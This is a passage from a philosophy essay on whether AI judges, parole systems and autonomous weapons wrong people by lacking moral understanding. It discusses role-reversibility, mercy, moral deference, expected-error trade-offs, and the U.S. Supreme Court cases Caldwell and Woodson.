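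Susienka can answer that the people who chose the procedure respected defendants in general, but that nobody attended to this one. She warns against spreading the moral weight so thinly that no one feels it. Her argument therefore also needs the claim that choosing a good procedure for everybody is not enough to respect each person who goes through it. That claim is plausible when a doctor has to tell a family that treatment will end, but less so for donor kidneys, which are allocated partly by points systems. A patient on the waiting list might well prefer such a system to a committee that looked into her life and felt the gravity of its choice.

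### Inattentive judges and human signatures

A judge who takes forty guilty pleas in a morning can't dwell on what each sentence means, and some judges wouldn't even if they had time. By Susienka's standard, they fail the people in front of them. She would presumably agree, since she says it is so much the worse for us if such decisions leave us cold. But then a right to a *human* decision, which she ends up defending, doesn't guarantee what she argues people deserve. She would have to defend a right to a decider who understands, which existing courts must already deny to many defendants.

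One could reply that the inattentive judge at least had a duty to the driver and broke it. He can reproach her, and her colleagues can tell her to do better, whereas a machine has no duty to break. This is a real difference, though it is odd to count it in the judge's favour. The driver gets no more understanding from her than from the machine, only somebody to blame. Susienka thinks that holding one another responsible is part of how people recognise each other as moral agents, so she could accept this version of the argument. That version makes answerability the main thing judges owe defendants, and understanding one of the things they must answer for.

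Some defendants fare worse than this with a human judge. If a judge looks at a young black man and at once assumes he is dangerous, she has done more than withhold recognition. Susienka accepts that people who have suffered biased treatment might prefer an AI judge, and she doesn't want to stop them from having one. This concession may cost her more than she allows. A machine that recognises nobody might offend less against respect than a person who looks straight at the defendant and sees a type, provided the machine has not absorbed the same prejudice. (Susienka reports that COMPAS more often wrongly marked black defendants as likely to reoffend; the company that owns it rejects many of the criticisms.)

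Susienka doubts that the obvious compromise, in which a machine recommends a sentence and a human judge signs it, would protect anyone's dignity, because judges would be under pressure to agree with the machine and would seldom overrule it. She cites the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warned in 2019 that human supervisors could become "moral crumple zones" that absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. Language models make the problem worse. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) points out that one kind of AI can recommend whatever result the most similar past cases had and another can write the reasons, which leaves an overworked official with nothing to do but approve. The article raises the possibility that thinking is a duty officials cannot delegate.

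These are good doubts about how people would behave. In principle, though, a judge could read the file, picture the ten years, agree with the recommendation and make it her own. She would then have done everything Susienka asks, regardless of where the number came from. Merely signing the recommendation would not be enough, just as it would not be enough if a clerk had drafted the sentence.

A harder case is a judge who thinks ten years is too long but signs because the machine has a better record than she does. She knows what the sentence means for the driver and takes responsibility for it, but she cannot see why it is right. The philosopher Ferreira argues that following guidance can be valuable even for people who don't understand its justification. Susienka's phrase "endorsing this judgment" may or may not cover this kind of trust, and the practical reach of her argument depends a good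 deal on whether it does.

### What people lose by handing decisions over

Susienka's other main claim is that people who hand over grave decisions diminish themselves. A judge who has to apply the law to one person after another repeatedly sees its effects, and this keeps open the question of whether the law is good. Susienka borrows the point from the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who holds that in a free society any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. Suppose a statute sets a ten-year minimum sentence for anyone involved in an armed robbery. A judge who must impose it on the getaway driver may become convinced that the statute is unjust, and may say so. A matched machine might print the same protest, but nobody would have become convinced of it by sentencing the driver.

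She extends the claim to citizens by drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracy decays when people lose their sense of "effective responsibility" and feel that nothing they contribute matters. She fears that if machines infer our preferences from our data and act on them, we may come to see ourselves and each other as having nothing to offer.

Much of this is prediction. People who stop making hard decisions may lose the ability or the will to make them, or they may put their effort into other public questions, and someone who cares only about results would want to know which. The argument also claims that exercising this kind of responsibility belongs to a life worthy of a human being. That claim isn't a prediction, but very few people are judges, so automating sentencing takes this responsibility away from very few. Tamez and Symons separate the dignity judges have as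 human beings, which nobody can take away, from the dignity of their office, which depends on their role and social position and can shrink. That distinction fits the case better, because a judge who only reads out a machine's sentences is as much a person as before but holds a lesser office. It would take a separate argument to show that this wrongs her or anyone else.

Susienka defends a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, probably those about liberty, health and relationships, and wants public deliberation to decide which cases qualify. She allows that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall, as long as people are honest about the compromise. When a 2021 poll found that over half of Europeans would support replacing some legislators with AI, she took it as a reason to ask how people had come to trust each other so little.

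Consent affects Susienka's two claims differently. A defendant who asks for an AI judge can waive the respect that a human judge owed him, but he can't consent on behalf of the judge or his fellow citizens to whatever they lose when judges stop judging. So if handing decisions to machines diminishes the people who do it, Susienka has to explain why defendants should be free to choose an AI judge.

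### Judges who could be judged

The American legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) put the defendant's claim in terms of political equality. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, they argue that judgment in a liberal democracy must have *role-reversibility*, meaning that the person judging and the person judged could each have been in the other's place. Citizens of a democracy are collectively responsible for judgment and don't receive it from an oracle. A juror should therefore be able to say that the verdict applies constraints we have placed on ourselves, and that someone else happens to be answering to them this time. The defendant should be able to say that we run this process ourselves, and that someone else happens to be running it today. Neither could honestly say this if the juror were permanently outside the law's reach.

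Their model is the criminal jury, although they don't claim that juries were created for the sake of role-reversibility. They think jurors respond to the act of judging as human beings rather than as officials, so a jury trial is a way of acknowledging the burden judgment places on people, even when a professional judge would have reached the same verdict. They hold that role-reversibility has intrinsic value even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate. Their position also implies that courts will be ready for robot judges when there are robot defendants.

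Does any of this require understanding? Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say that being open to judgment helps deciders respect the gravity of a decision from the point of view of those affected. Frank Pasquale, who reviewed their article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, goes further. He thinks a person facing prison should be heard by someone who can feel, as well as know, how boring and violent prison is.

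But role-reversibility does not require any particular state of mind. A juror who daydreams through the evidence and votes with the majority satisfies it, since he could be tried tomorrow. A foreign judge who once served ten years in prison understands the sentence better than almost any other judge, yet she fails the test if she has full diplomatic immunity. At most, being at risk of a punishment tends to make people think harder about it, but that is a causal claim with many exceptions.

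Without understanding, the argument from self-rule remains, but it fits some ordinary courts poorly. An immigration judge who is a citizen can't be deported, and a juvenile court judge can't be tried as a child. Even if we stretch "could have stood in the place of" to include an immigration judge who could have been born abroad, the person facing deportation still can't say that this is a constraint we placed on ourselves, because he had no part in making it. A defender might conclude that deportation hearings are defective for this reason, but most people who like role-reversibility probably didn't expect it to imply this.

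The joking remark about robot defendants deserves to be taken seriously. Pasquale doubts that anyone could truly punish a robot. It might look remorseful on its way to jail, but he regards that as a simulation of remorse. He also notes other scholars' warning that companies could use robots with legal personality to shield themselves from liability. Suppose the law did apply to machines, and a convicted machine was switched off for ten years and then restarted. It would be fully subject to judgment in the formal sense, but it might lose nothing it cared about. If Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would not want such a machine to sentence the driver, then they value more than reversibility.

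Afrouzi, whose syntax monster predicts rulings from patterns in texts, had earlier criticized role-reversibility on different grounds. In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Afrouzi (2023) argues that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. It could then be necessary for democratic government only as long as humans do the judging. He objects to AI judges because he thinks their rulings lack a normative basis, but he thinks the objection from role-reversibility may fail.

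One such end might be to prevent a class of people from applying harsh laws that they will never face themselves. A machine has no class interests of its own. The people who commission and control it might put themselves above the law, but a legislature could address that by requiring ministers and programmers to come before the same machine as everybody else. Citizens who had chosen the machine, and who were all liable to face it, could still say that they had placed these constraints on themselves, though not that one of them was applying the constraints. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson need it to matter a great deal that a fellow citizen applies them, and self-rule alone doesn't obviously make it matter, since citizens already delegate much of what they collectively decide.

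### Mercy

In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) offer a reason why it might matter. They argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that mercy cannot be automated, even in principle. In a lecture summarized in UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Brennan-Marquez makes the milder claim that the merciful part of judging will be "far harder to automate". His reason is that justice concerns what people deserve, while mercy is by definition undeserved and legal rules cannot fully explain it.

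If no rule fully explains mercy, nobody can program it as a list of rules. But a system that had learned from the decisions of merciful judges might shorten the same sentences by the same amounts as they would, and a matched decider does so by definition. So the claim that such a system cannot show mercy has to be that these reductions would not *be* mercy.

The argument from mercy has some force. Suppose a court reduces one in twenty prison sentences by lottery. The prisoners who benefit don't deserve the reduction, and no legal rule picks them out, yet nobody would call it mercy, because no one was moved by what prison would do to them. Mercy seems to require someone who sees the harm that a deserved punishment will cause and chooses to spare the person some of it. If so, the argument depends on both understanding and caring, much more clearly than role-reversibility does.

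It is less clear that mercy requires a judge who could also be judged. The traditional givers of mercy are God and the king, and neither could be put on trial. The British monarch still holds the prerogative of mercy and is immune from prosecution. If these are cases of mercy, a being can be merciful without sharing the prisoner's legal position.

Mercy is also an awkward basis for a complaint. If nobody deserves mercy, the driver can't complain that he didn't get it. He might instead claim a right to a decider who is *able* to show it, much as someone who asks for a favour by letter can object if nobody is there to read it. That claim seems reasonable where the law leaves the sentencer some discretion, but if a statute fixes the term, a merciful judge can offer him little more than sympathy.

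### Consideration and reciprocity

A more modest proposal concerns the people who use automated systems rather than the nature of machines. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, observe that many scholars think it wrong to decide loans or parole with a system whose workings nobody can follow, but have no agreed explanation of why a transparent system would be morally better. Grant and colleagues suggest that decision-makers owe *duties of consideration* to the people they decide about. These duties are partly epistemic, concerning what the decision-maker finds out and has reason to believe, and partly practical.

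Suppose a prisoner seeking parole has spent four years learning a trade. To consider him properly, the parole board presumably has to find out about the trade and give it the weight it deserves. If the board simply follows a score from an opaque system, it decides his case without knowing whether the trade, or anything else relevant about him, raised the score, lowered it or made no difference.

This account avoids the difficulty of locating the wrong, because the board is clearly an agent with duties. It also requires much less than Susienka does. A board whose members felt nothing for the prisoner, and had never imagined being in a cell, could still weigh every relevant fact about him and fulfil its duties completely. The objection is to opacity, so a printed chart that the board can read and question may be acceptable even though a chart understands nothing. Grant and colleagues claim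 only that automated systems *sometimes* violate these duties, and that a violation weighs heavily against using an opaque system.

John Tasioulas, whom Susienka cites in support of a right to a human decision, argues in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2024) that the debate about AI judges has dwelt on outputs, such as whether rulings conform to the law, and neglected the process. The process includes whether the court can explain its decision, whether anyone is answerable for it, and whether there is reciprocity between judge and judged. The paper opens with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. Those who treat slaves hurry from one patient to the next, give orders based on experience, and don't explain the illness. Those who treat free citizens talk with the patient and his friends, learn from them, and prescribe nothing until they have won his agreement.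 Tasioulas does not conclude that AI could never properly replace a human judge.

Plato's contrast is a good one, but a machine could fall on either side of it. A machine that listened to the patient, explained the diagnosis and waited until he was persuaded would behave much more like the free citizens' doctor than many real doctors do. Answerability and reciprocity are harder for a machine to provide, because they require someone the patient can hold to account and who is on an equal footing with him. But a person could meet both requirements while understanding very little, like the inattentive judge.

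### Dignity and killing by machine

Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, raised the same concern about weapons. In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, written as the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, he called on states to suspend work on lethal robots that select their own targets. He asked whether it might be inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, even if such machines obeyed the laws of war and saved lives on average. Heyns thought that a human being should make the decision and take responsibility for each life lost. He wrote that machines have neither morality nor mortality, and so should not have the power of life and death over people. In later work he argued that a machine that kills people treats them as mere objects.

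Heyns can't appeal to a professional relationship, as Susienka does, because a soldier is not the enemy's doctor or judge. His argument has to rest on the dignity of the person killed, and it then seems to prove too much. A gunner who shells a map reference doesn't know who is there, and gives the men he kills no more individual thought than a machine would. Yet few people think that shelling soldiers from a distance violates their dignity in a way that shooting them at close range does not. Heyns at least avoids the awkward position of Purves and colleagues, who objected to the mine that spares children but not to the one that kills them. He counted the machine's lack of morality and mortality among the reasons for banning mines.

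A defender can say that the gunner decided that the people at that spot should die and has to live with that decision. The commander who launches an autonomous weapon also makes a decision, but has less say over whom it will hit. Eggert (2023), in *Autonomised harming*, notes that artificial agents are hard to fit into a morality of harming based on rights and duties, since they have neither. If the weapon has no duties, it can't violate the rights of the people it kills, just as an avalanche can't. The commander can, so we should ask how much thought she gave to the people the weapon might kill, just as we should ask this about the gunner.

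The appeal to dignity is most convincing where a human would otherwise have looked at the victim, as when a guard at a checkpoint has a frightened man in her sights. Replacing her with a machine removes a moment when one person sees another and might hold her fire. But if she might hold her fire when the machine would shoot, the two could lead to different outcomes, and part of what we want from her is a better result.

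### Wrongs that nobody could notice

If the machine matches the human judge in its rulings and its conduct in court, the driver will never notice that it lacks understanding. Some people will doubt that he has grounds to complain about something he could never detect.

Two cases count against this doubt. An election clerk throws a ballot away unread, and the voter's candidate loses by a million votes. A hiring committee throws away an application from someone who would not have got the job anyway. The voter and the applicant never find out, and their lives go no differently, but both have been wronged.

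This answers the sceptic but gives the driver little support. The voter was entitled to have his ballot counted, and the applicant had been led to expect a reading, so each was already owed a duty. The driver has yet to establish that the decider has a duty to understand his sentence. Both cases also involve deceit. We can remove it by imagining a state that openly announces that a machine passes sentence and understands nothing. The driver would then know that the machine lacked understanding, although nothing in its conduct revealed this. Some readers will think his complaint is as strong as ever, and others may find that it was the thought of his being fooled that had bothered them.

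Our inability to detect understanding is a bigger problem for a legal right to it. Nobody can see whether a judge has grasped what ten years in prison means or is thinking about something else while looking attentive. A court of appeal can check that she heard the defendant, gave reasons and put her name to the sentence, but not that she understood. In practice, a law that guaranteed understanding would guarantee only those three things.

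## The case for deferring to whoever decides best

The judge disagrees with the getaway driver's ten-year sentence but signs it because she trusts the machine's better record. This is *moral deference*, which means accepting a moral verdict because a trusted source gives it, without grasping the reasons for it. If she is right to sign, the understanding requirement is harder to defend, because she has set aside her own understanding of the case for the sake of a better result.

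### Why it seems odd to take someone's word

Hardly anyone objects to deference about facts. In Pierson and Gibert's interview *Sarah McGrath: Are there moral experts?*, McGrath, a Princeton philosopher, describes a man who turns left because his wife has a better sense of direction, which seems sensible. But suppose he has also stopped eating meat. When friends ask why, he says it seems fine to him but his wife told him it's wrong. Most people find this peculiar, even if his wife is usually right.

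McGrath calls deference *pure* when the person deferring already has all the relevant facts and trusts the other person simply as a better judge of right and wrong. A student who accepts a historian's view about which Nazi was the worst is mostly deferring about who did what, so that isn't pure deference. The puzzle McGrath set out in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009) is why pure deference strikes people as odd. If moral questions have correct answers, some people are presumably better than others at finding them, and trusting those people should seem as ordinary as trusting a physicist. The view that morality is only a matter of taste would not explain the oddness, because most people don't treat morality that way.

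Hills explains the oddity by saying that the husband gives up moral understanding and, with it, the chance to refuse a steak for the reasons that make refusing right. McGrath has a similar explanation. She defended it against rival accounts in an August 2026 talk, *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, partly by considering artificial moral advisers, which are AI systems that help people work out what they ought to do. *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, a 2025 paper on such systems, warns that people who habitually leave their moral decisions to AI risk letting their moral faculties waste away.

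But Hills thinks some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do, and then do it, than to judge for themselves. Similarly, a temperate person stops at one glass of wine, but someone who knows he can't stop at one would be unwise to try. Howell, in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2014), allows that the risk of doing something wrong might almost always outweigh the value of judging for oneself. That value could still give people a pro tanto reason to judge for themselves.

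Both positions allow the judge to sign. Understanding a sentence may well be better than taking it on trust, but that is an ideal for the judge's character, and the driver serves the extra years if she pursues it and gets the sentence wrong.

### Good reasons to ask

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) denies that moral deference is odd. People ask each other for moral advice all the time. In one example, Susan's friends are playing pranks on a new girl in her class. Susan can't tell whether this is teasing or bullying, and she suspects that she is making excuses for her friends. She asks someone else and accepts the answer, and nobody would criticise her for doing so.

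Sliwa gives two reasons why such advice is worth taking. Our own judgment may be biased, and we often can't correct a bias even when we know about it. Other people may also be better at certain moral distinctions, much as a radiologist who has seen thousands of X-rays is better at telling a tumour from a harmless blotch. A doctor might ask a colleague to read a friend's scan for these reasons. Hills distinguishes advice, which guides a person's own reflection, from testimony, which the person simply believes. Sliwa answers that Susan may do better not to reflect further, because her bias could distort her thinking again.

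Sliwa argues that when deference looks bad, something other than the deference is wrong. A man who phones a friend to ask whether to ruin his suit to save a drowning child is shockingly ignorant, but given his ignorance, phoning is the best thing he can do. The ethics of eating meat is controversial, so one friend's opinion is not a reliable guide to it, just as one expert's opinion can't settle whether a disputed painting is a Monet. In other cases, people ask for advice only to have somebody to blame.

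She also reverses the argument from moral worth. Someone who seeks reliable advice because she wants to do right is acting for a good reason. If she refuses advice she believes is reliable, she deserves blame, and more blame if she refuses so that her action will have moral worth. The driver might make this complaint about a judge who rejected a better recommendation in order to keep the verdict her own.

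But Sliwa's point about controversy complicates deference in sentencing. Experienced judges disagree about what an accomplice to armed robbery deserves, so the driver's judge needs evidence that the machine is reliable on this question. McGrath thinks such evidence is hard to get. Anyone can check a weather app by going outside, but we have to use our own moral judgment to find out which of two moral philosophers is more reliable. Sliwa replies that we can't independently check our own judgment either. That is true, but it only puts the judge and the machine on an equal footing, and *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that moral deference seems suspicious because it is deference to an equal. If that explanation is right, deferring to a clearly better judge would be unobjectionable.

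McGrath offers a partial test. If two people have often disagreed, and one has usually come round to the other's view after further thought, she has some reason to trust the other about their current disagreements. Judges could try this with a machine by recording the cases in which they disagreed with it, reconsidering them a year later, and counting how often they changed their minds. But a persuasive machine would pass this test as easily as a wise one. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) discusses Klincewicz and Frank's warning that an AI built to detect objective moral facts may mistake bias for fact if it has no reliable way of finding those facts. Judges who shared the AI's bias would keep coming round to its view.

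### Enoch's argument and the size of the stakes

In *A defense of moral deference*, Enoch (2014) argues that deferring can be a duty because, other things being equal, people are morally required to minimise their risk of doing wrong. Sometimes deferring to a moral expert lowers a person's risk, and then she ought to defer, however odd it feels.

Enoch takes the oddness seriously and traces it to the emotions that go with moral judgments. These emotions are usually about particular things that are good or bad, such as an animal's pain, rather than wrongness in the abstract. The husband who gives up meat on his wife's word may want to avoid doing wrong yet feel nothing for the animals. We may reasonably think something is missing in him, but this doesn't show he should have ignored her.

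The argument is most compelling when other people bear the risk. A climber may refuse a guide because she wants to learn the mountain for herself, since she is the one who suffers if she gets lost. But she can't refuse one on behalf of a party of schoolchildren. A judge never serves the sentences she passes, so she is always in the position of the climber who is responsible for others.

Enoch's argument also gains force as the stakes rise. Suppose a judge would be wrong in 12% of cases and a source available to her would be wrong in 9%. By relying on herself, she adds three percentage points to the chance of a wrong decision. That is a small expected loss if the decision is about a weekend's leave from prison, but a much larger one if it is about ten years of someone's life. The understanding requirement applies to grave decisions because they are grave, yet on Enoch's argument those are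 the decisions in which insisting on one's own understanding puts the most at risk.

A defender of understanding can reply that it also matters more as the stakes rise. Few people care whether the decision-maker who issues a parking fine understands what it means to them, but many more would care about this with a life sentence. If the value of being understood grew in proportion to the harm of a mistake, higher stakes would favour neither side. But that value seems more likely to level off. A sentence that is ten years too long is perhaps ten times as bad as one that is a year too long, but it is hard to believe that being sentenced by a decision-maker who doesn't understand is also ten times as bad in the longer case.

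Enoch's principle holds only when other things are equal, and this gives the defender a better reply. If Susienka is right, handing the driver's case to a machine wrongs him even when the machine decides correctly. The ministry would then reduce the risk of wronging him through an incorrect decision, but it would be certain to wrong him by handing over his case, so Enoch's principle alone can't settle what it should do. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) takes the opposite view, that developers need not establish that a language model has genuine moral understanding before deploying it, because what matters is whether people can trust it to speak and act acceptably. That is reasonable if only the system's behavior matters, but Susienka denies this.

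### Facts and values in court and in hospital

In *Moral Testimony: Once More with Feeling* (2016), Guy Fletcher uses capital punishment to distinguish factual from moral deference. It is not odd to take an expert's word on how much pain a method of execution causes, whether executions deter murder, or how many condemned prisoners later turn out to be innocent. But Fletcher finds it odd for someone who knows all this and thinks the death penalty is permissible to conclude that it is wrong just because somebody else says so.

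A judge faces both sorts of question about the same defendant. If a program estimates that he has a 30% chance of reconviction within two years, she can treat the estimate much like a weather forecast, and researchers can check such estimates against what released prisoners go on to do. She also has to decide how many years he deserves, and nothing that happens afterwards will show that six was the right number.

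A judge can easily defer to a program on a moral question while believing that she is deferring only on a fact. If the program reports only that the defendant is "high risk", somebody has already decided that a 30% chance of reoffending counts as high, and perhaps that a conviction for shoplifting counts as reoffending. Whether that much risk justifies a longer sentence is a moral question, and a judge who treats the label as a reason to lengthen the sentence has deferred on that question.

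Fletcher points out that people can also use a moral verdict as evidence about the facts. Suppose the judge has six years in mind and the machine recommends four. If she knows that it usually weighs things as she does, she may suspect that its recommendation reflects something in the file that she missed. She looks again and finds a medical report showing that the defendant was in withdrawal when police took his confession. She then reduces the sentence for a reason she understands, and hardly anyone would object to the machine's role.

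In medicine, the corresponding pair is a diagnosis and a decision to stop treatment. A doctor who accepts a specialist's reading of a brain scan, or an estimate that the patient has a one in fifty chance of waking, is deferring about a fact. What the patient would have wanted is also a factual question, though a hard one, and her sister may know more about it than anybody. But someone still has to decide whether that chance is worth another month on a ventilator, and a colleague who calls further treatment "futile" may be answering that question while seeming to report a prognosis.

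Many hospitals have ethicists whom doctors can call in such cases, and Pierson and Gibert compare this to calling a cardiologist about an abnormal heart rhythm. McGrath wonders whether the ethicist has better moral judgment or just more time and more experience of how such cases turn out. If it is the latter, the doctor is deferring largely on matters of fact, and there is little to worry about. McGrath also distinguishes knowing more from having the right to decide. A patient who is awake and competent may refuse the ventilator even if she isn't the most reliable judge of what she ought to do. Enoch's argument is about whose judgment a decision-maker should trust, and it can't by itself show that the decision belongs to somebody else.

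### What the person who passes on a verdict must understand

If the judge or doctor defers, how much she still has to understand depends on how she uses the recommendation. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers the view that the output of an AI more reliable than human experts should *preempt*, or replace, a person's own reasons. Lange prefers a *total evidence* view, on which the output is one reason that a person weighs together with everything else she knows. On the preemption view, a judge needs to know little more than that the AI is reliable, whereas on the total evidence view she needs her own assessment of the case.

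Sliwa gives an example that favours the second view. A doctor you have every reason to trust tells you to cure a headache with a spoonful of cyanide. Simply believing him would kill you. A judge likewise needs to understand enough about sentencing to balk at ten years for stealing a bicycle.

But she can't reject every result that surprises her. Any advantage the machine has over her must come from the cases where their conclusions differ, so if she overrules it in all of those, she might as well not have consulted it. Her understanding is most useful for catching absurd results and noticing information the machine never had, such as a witness's hesitation in court. She also has to know exactly what it predicts, because a prediction of any reconviction is not a prediction of violence. And she has to know what prison does to people, or she would have no reason to care whether she or the machine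 is more reliable.

This is less than Hills's moral understanding, because the judge may still be unable to explain why ten years is right. She can sometimes learn the explanation from her source. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes testimony that a listener merely defers to from testimony that speaker and listener treat as a cooperative exchange, and argues that the cooperative kind can pass on moral understanding. A doctor who hears an ethicist's reasons for stopping treatment, and questions the ethicist about them, can then answer a family who ask why the hospital won't wait another week. If the doctor has only a verdict, she can honestly tell them only that she is following a recommendation she can't explain.

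Written reasons may influence people less than a conversation does. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which the chatbot's advice about a moral dilemma influenced people whether or not it came with an argument. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, although bad reasons could make it less persuasive. These experiments measured persuasion, so the participants may have understood arguments that didn't persuade them. Still, a judge's signature under a well-argued page is poor evidence that the argument influenced her decision to sign.

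Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, think artificial moral advisers should inspire people to act well instead of merely telling them what to do. That makes sense for someone who wants to become a better person. It is less help to a judge who has to pass sentence this afternoon, because the judge's moral growth matters little to the defendant.

### What understanding would have to be worth

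If understanding is valuable in itself and accuracy is valuable too, someone choosing between deciders needs to know how much accuracy to give up for understanding. Suppose a parole service has 1,000 cases to decide. One decider understands what is at stake for the prisoners and gets 12% of the cases wrong, while another lacks that understanding but gets only 9% wrong. Choosing the first decider means 120 wrong decisions instead of 90.

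Count each wrong decision as 1, and let *w* be the weight of the wrong that a prisoner suffers when the decider doesn't understand. That wrong happens in every case, including those decided correctly, so the totals are:

- with the understanding decider: 120
- with the other decider: 90 + 1,000*w*

The understanding decider is preferable only if 120 is less than 90 + 1,000*w*, so *w* must exceed 0.03. In general, *w* must exceed the difference between the two error rates. Matched deciders have the same error rate, so any *w* above zero is enough. Comparing them can therefore help a reader decide whether understanding has any value of its own, but not how much.

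If a wrong decision means an unnecessary year in prison and each day is equally bad, then 0.03 of a wrong decision is about eleven days. A prisoner who would serve eleven extra days to have his case heard by someone who understood it should be roughly indifferent between the two deciders. Some prisoners would probably accept the extra days, and others would think the trade absurd. If the gap were fifteen percentage points, as it was between the soldier and the machine Danaher imagined, the prisoner would have to serve about 55 extra days, and far fewer would agree to that.

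The calculation treats errors as independent, but a machine that decides every case can make the same mistake in all of them. Many parole boards deciding a thousand cases between them will make many different mistakes, whereas a single program might wrongly refuse everyone whose file has a gap, including people who spent those months in hospital. The 9% may be wrong for the same reason. If there is one chance in ten that a hidden flaw makes the true rate 40%, the expected error rate is 12.1%, and the machine's advantage disappears. But once somebody discovers the flaw, they may be able to correct it everywhere at once, which is not true of the prejudices of fifty parole boards.

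The kind of mistake also matters. Suppose the understanding decider's 120 errors are 40 dangerous prisoners released and 80 safe ones kept in, while the other decider's 90 are 60 released and 30 kept in. If a wrongful release is more than two and a half times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the other decider does worse even though it makes fewer mistakes, and even if *w* is zero. Nobody can say which decider is better without first settling how much worse a wrongful release is, and Moor wanted people to keep that kind of ranking of values for themselves. In practice, many wrongful refusals also never appear in the statistics, because nobody observes what a prisoner would have done if the board had released him.

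The most basic doubt is whether it makes sense to add these wrongs together. Someone who spends an extra year in prison has a far more serious complaint than someone who went home on the right day after a machine approved his release. One might think that no number of the smaller complaints can outweigh the larger one, in which case the more accurate decider is preferable however many people it fails to understand. But if everyone has a right to a decider who understands, one might equally think that a parole service can't violate a thousand people's rights to spare thirty others a mistake. In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch defend constraints that apply to each case separately, so that a court may convict when the evidence is strong enough in each trial, even though it can foresee that over many trials it will punish some innocent people. If understanding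 were a constraint of this kind, a parole service would have to ask whether each prisoner had a decider who understood, and couldn't weigh that against the total number of errors.

We can reach the same threshold without adding up different people's wrongs by asking which decider each prisoner would prefer for himself before the hearing. The machine lowers his chance of a wrong decision by three percentage points, but it is certain not to understand what is at stake for him, so he should choose it if *w* is less than 0.03. This works only if the average error rates apply to him. A prisoner who knows that four months in hospital left a gap in his file, and that the machine counts such gaps against prisoners, would be foolish to choose it merely because it makes fewer mistakes about other people.

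## What courts, statutes and medical rules require deciders to understand

Legislatures and courts have to choose between deciders without knowing the value of *w*. Their rules are evidence of what people in authority have been willing to require, and often of why, since judges publish their reasons and many statutes include a statement of purpose. A rule may exist to make decisions more accurate, to ensure that somebody answers for them, or to show respect for the person affected. A rule that exists only for accuracy would be unnecessary if a decider without understanding were equally accurate, so it can't support the understanding requirement, even if it is solemnly worded.

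### Jurors who thought someone else would decide

Bobby Caldwell killed the owner of a small grocery store in Mississippi while robbing it. At the sentencing hearing, his lawyers asked the jurors to consider how serious it was to call for another person's death. The prosecutor said this was unfair and told the jurors that their decision was not final, because a higher court would automatically review a death sentence. The trial judge agreed in front of the jurors, and they sentenced Caldwell to death.

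In *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court vacated a death sentence, holding that jurors can't impose one if the state has led them to believe that responsibility for the decision lies elsewhere. This is probably the closest American law comes to requiring that deciders understand what is at stake. Justice Marshall wrote that the Court had always assumed that jurors in capital cases recognise the gravity of their task.

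But his reasons are mostly about error. An appeal court sees only a written record, presumes that the jury was right, and in Mississippi could not show mercy, so jurors who left the decision to it were really leaving it to nobody. Jurors who doubted that death was right might vote for it anyway to "send a message", trusting the judges to correct them. Only a death sentence went to review, so a jury could pass the decision upwards only by voting for death. And since the choice is so uncomfortable, jurors may be glad to hear that the state's most senior judges will make it for them. (They might be just as glad to hear that a very accurate program would check their work.)

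All these pressures make a death sentence more likely. The Court vacated Caldwell's sentence because it could not say that the prosecutor's remarks had made no difference, so the sentence was not reliable enough for the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishments. If Mississippi could have proved that the same twelve jurors would have voted for death without the remarks, it is hard to see what complaint Caldwell would have had on the Court's main ground.

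Marshall goes further in one passage, where he feared that a state might execute someone even though no sentencer had ever judged death to be the right punishment. That would be troubling even if death happened to be right, for much the same reason that Afrouzi gives against the syntax monster. But meeting this concern requires only that somebody actually make the judgment, and a juror can do that with little sense of what an execution is.

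The rule was also narrow. Justice O'Connor, who supplied the fifth vote, objected to the remarks because they were inaccurate and misleading, but she saw no constitutional bar to giving jurors accurate information about what happens after sentencing. The legal scholar Hoffmann notes that the Court has since been reluctant to overturn death sentences on this ground. In 1994 it let one stand although the jurors had heard that the defendant had already been sentenced to death for another murder. So the rule forbids the state to mislead jurors about their responsibility, but it doesn't require courts to check whether jurors feel it.

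### The lookout whom nobody could spare

James Woodson's case resembles the getaway driver's. According to the prosecution's evidence, he had been drinking heavily when Luby Waxton hit him and threatened to kill him to make him come along on a robbery. Woodson waited in the car as a lookout while Waxton and Leonard Tucker went into the shop, where Waxton shot the cashier dead. Tucker pleaded guilty to lesser charges and received twenty to thirty years. Woodson maintained his innocence, and the jury convicted him of first-degree murder. North Carolina law made death the automatic penalty, so nobody at his trial could give him a lighter sentence for having stayed in the car.

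The Supreme Court struck down that law in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976). Two of the five justices in the majority voted that way because they rejected the death penalty altogether. The other three reasoned that "the fundamental respect for humanity" behind the Eighth Amendment requires a sentencer to consider each offender's character and record and the circumstances of the crime. They wrote that a mandatory sentence treats the convicted as "a faceless, undifferentiated mass". They also wanted sentencing to be reliable, but they made respect an explicit purpose, which *Caldwell* does not.

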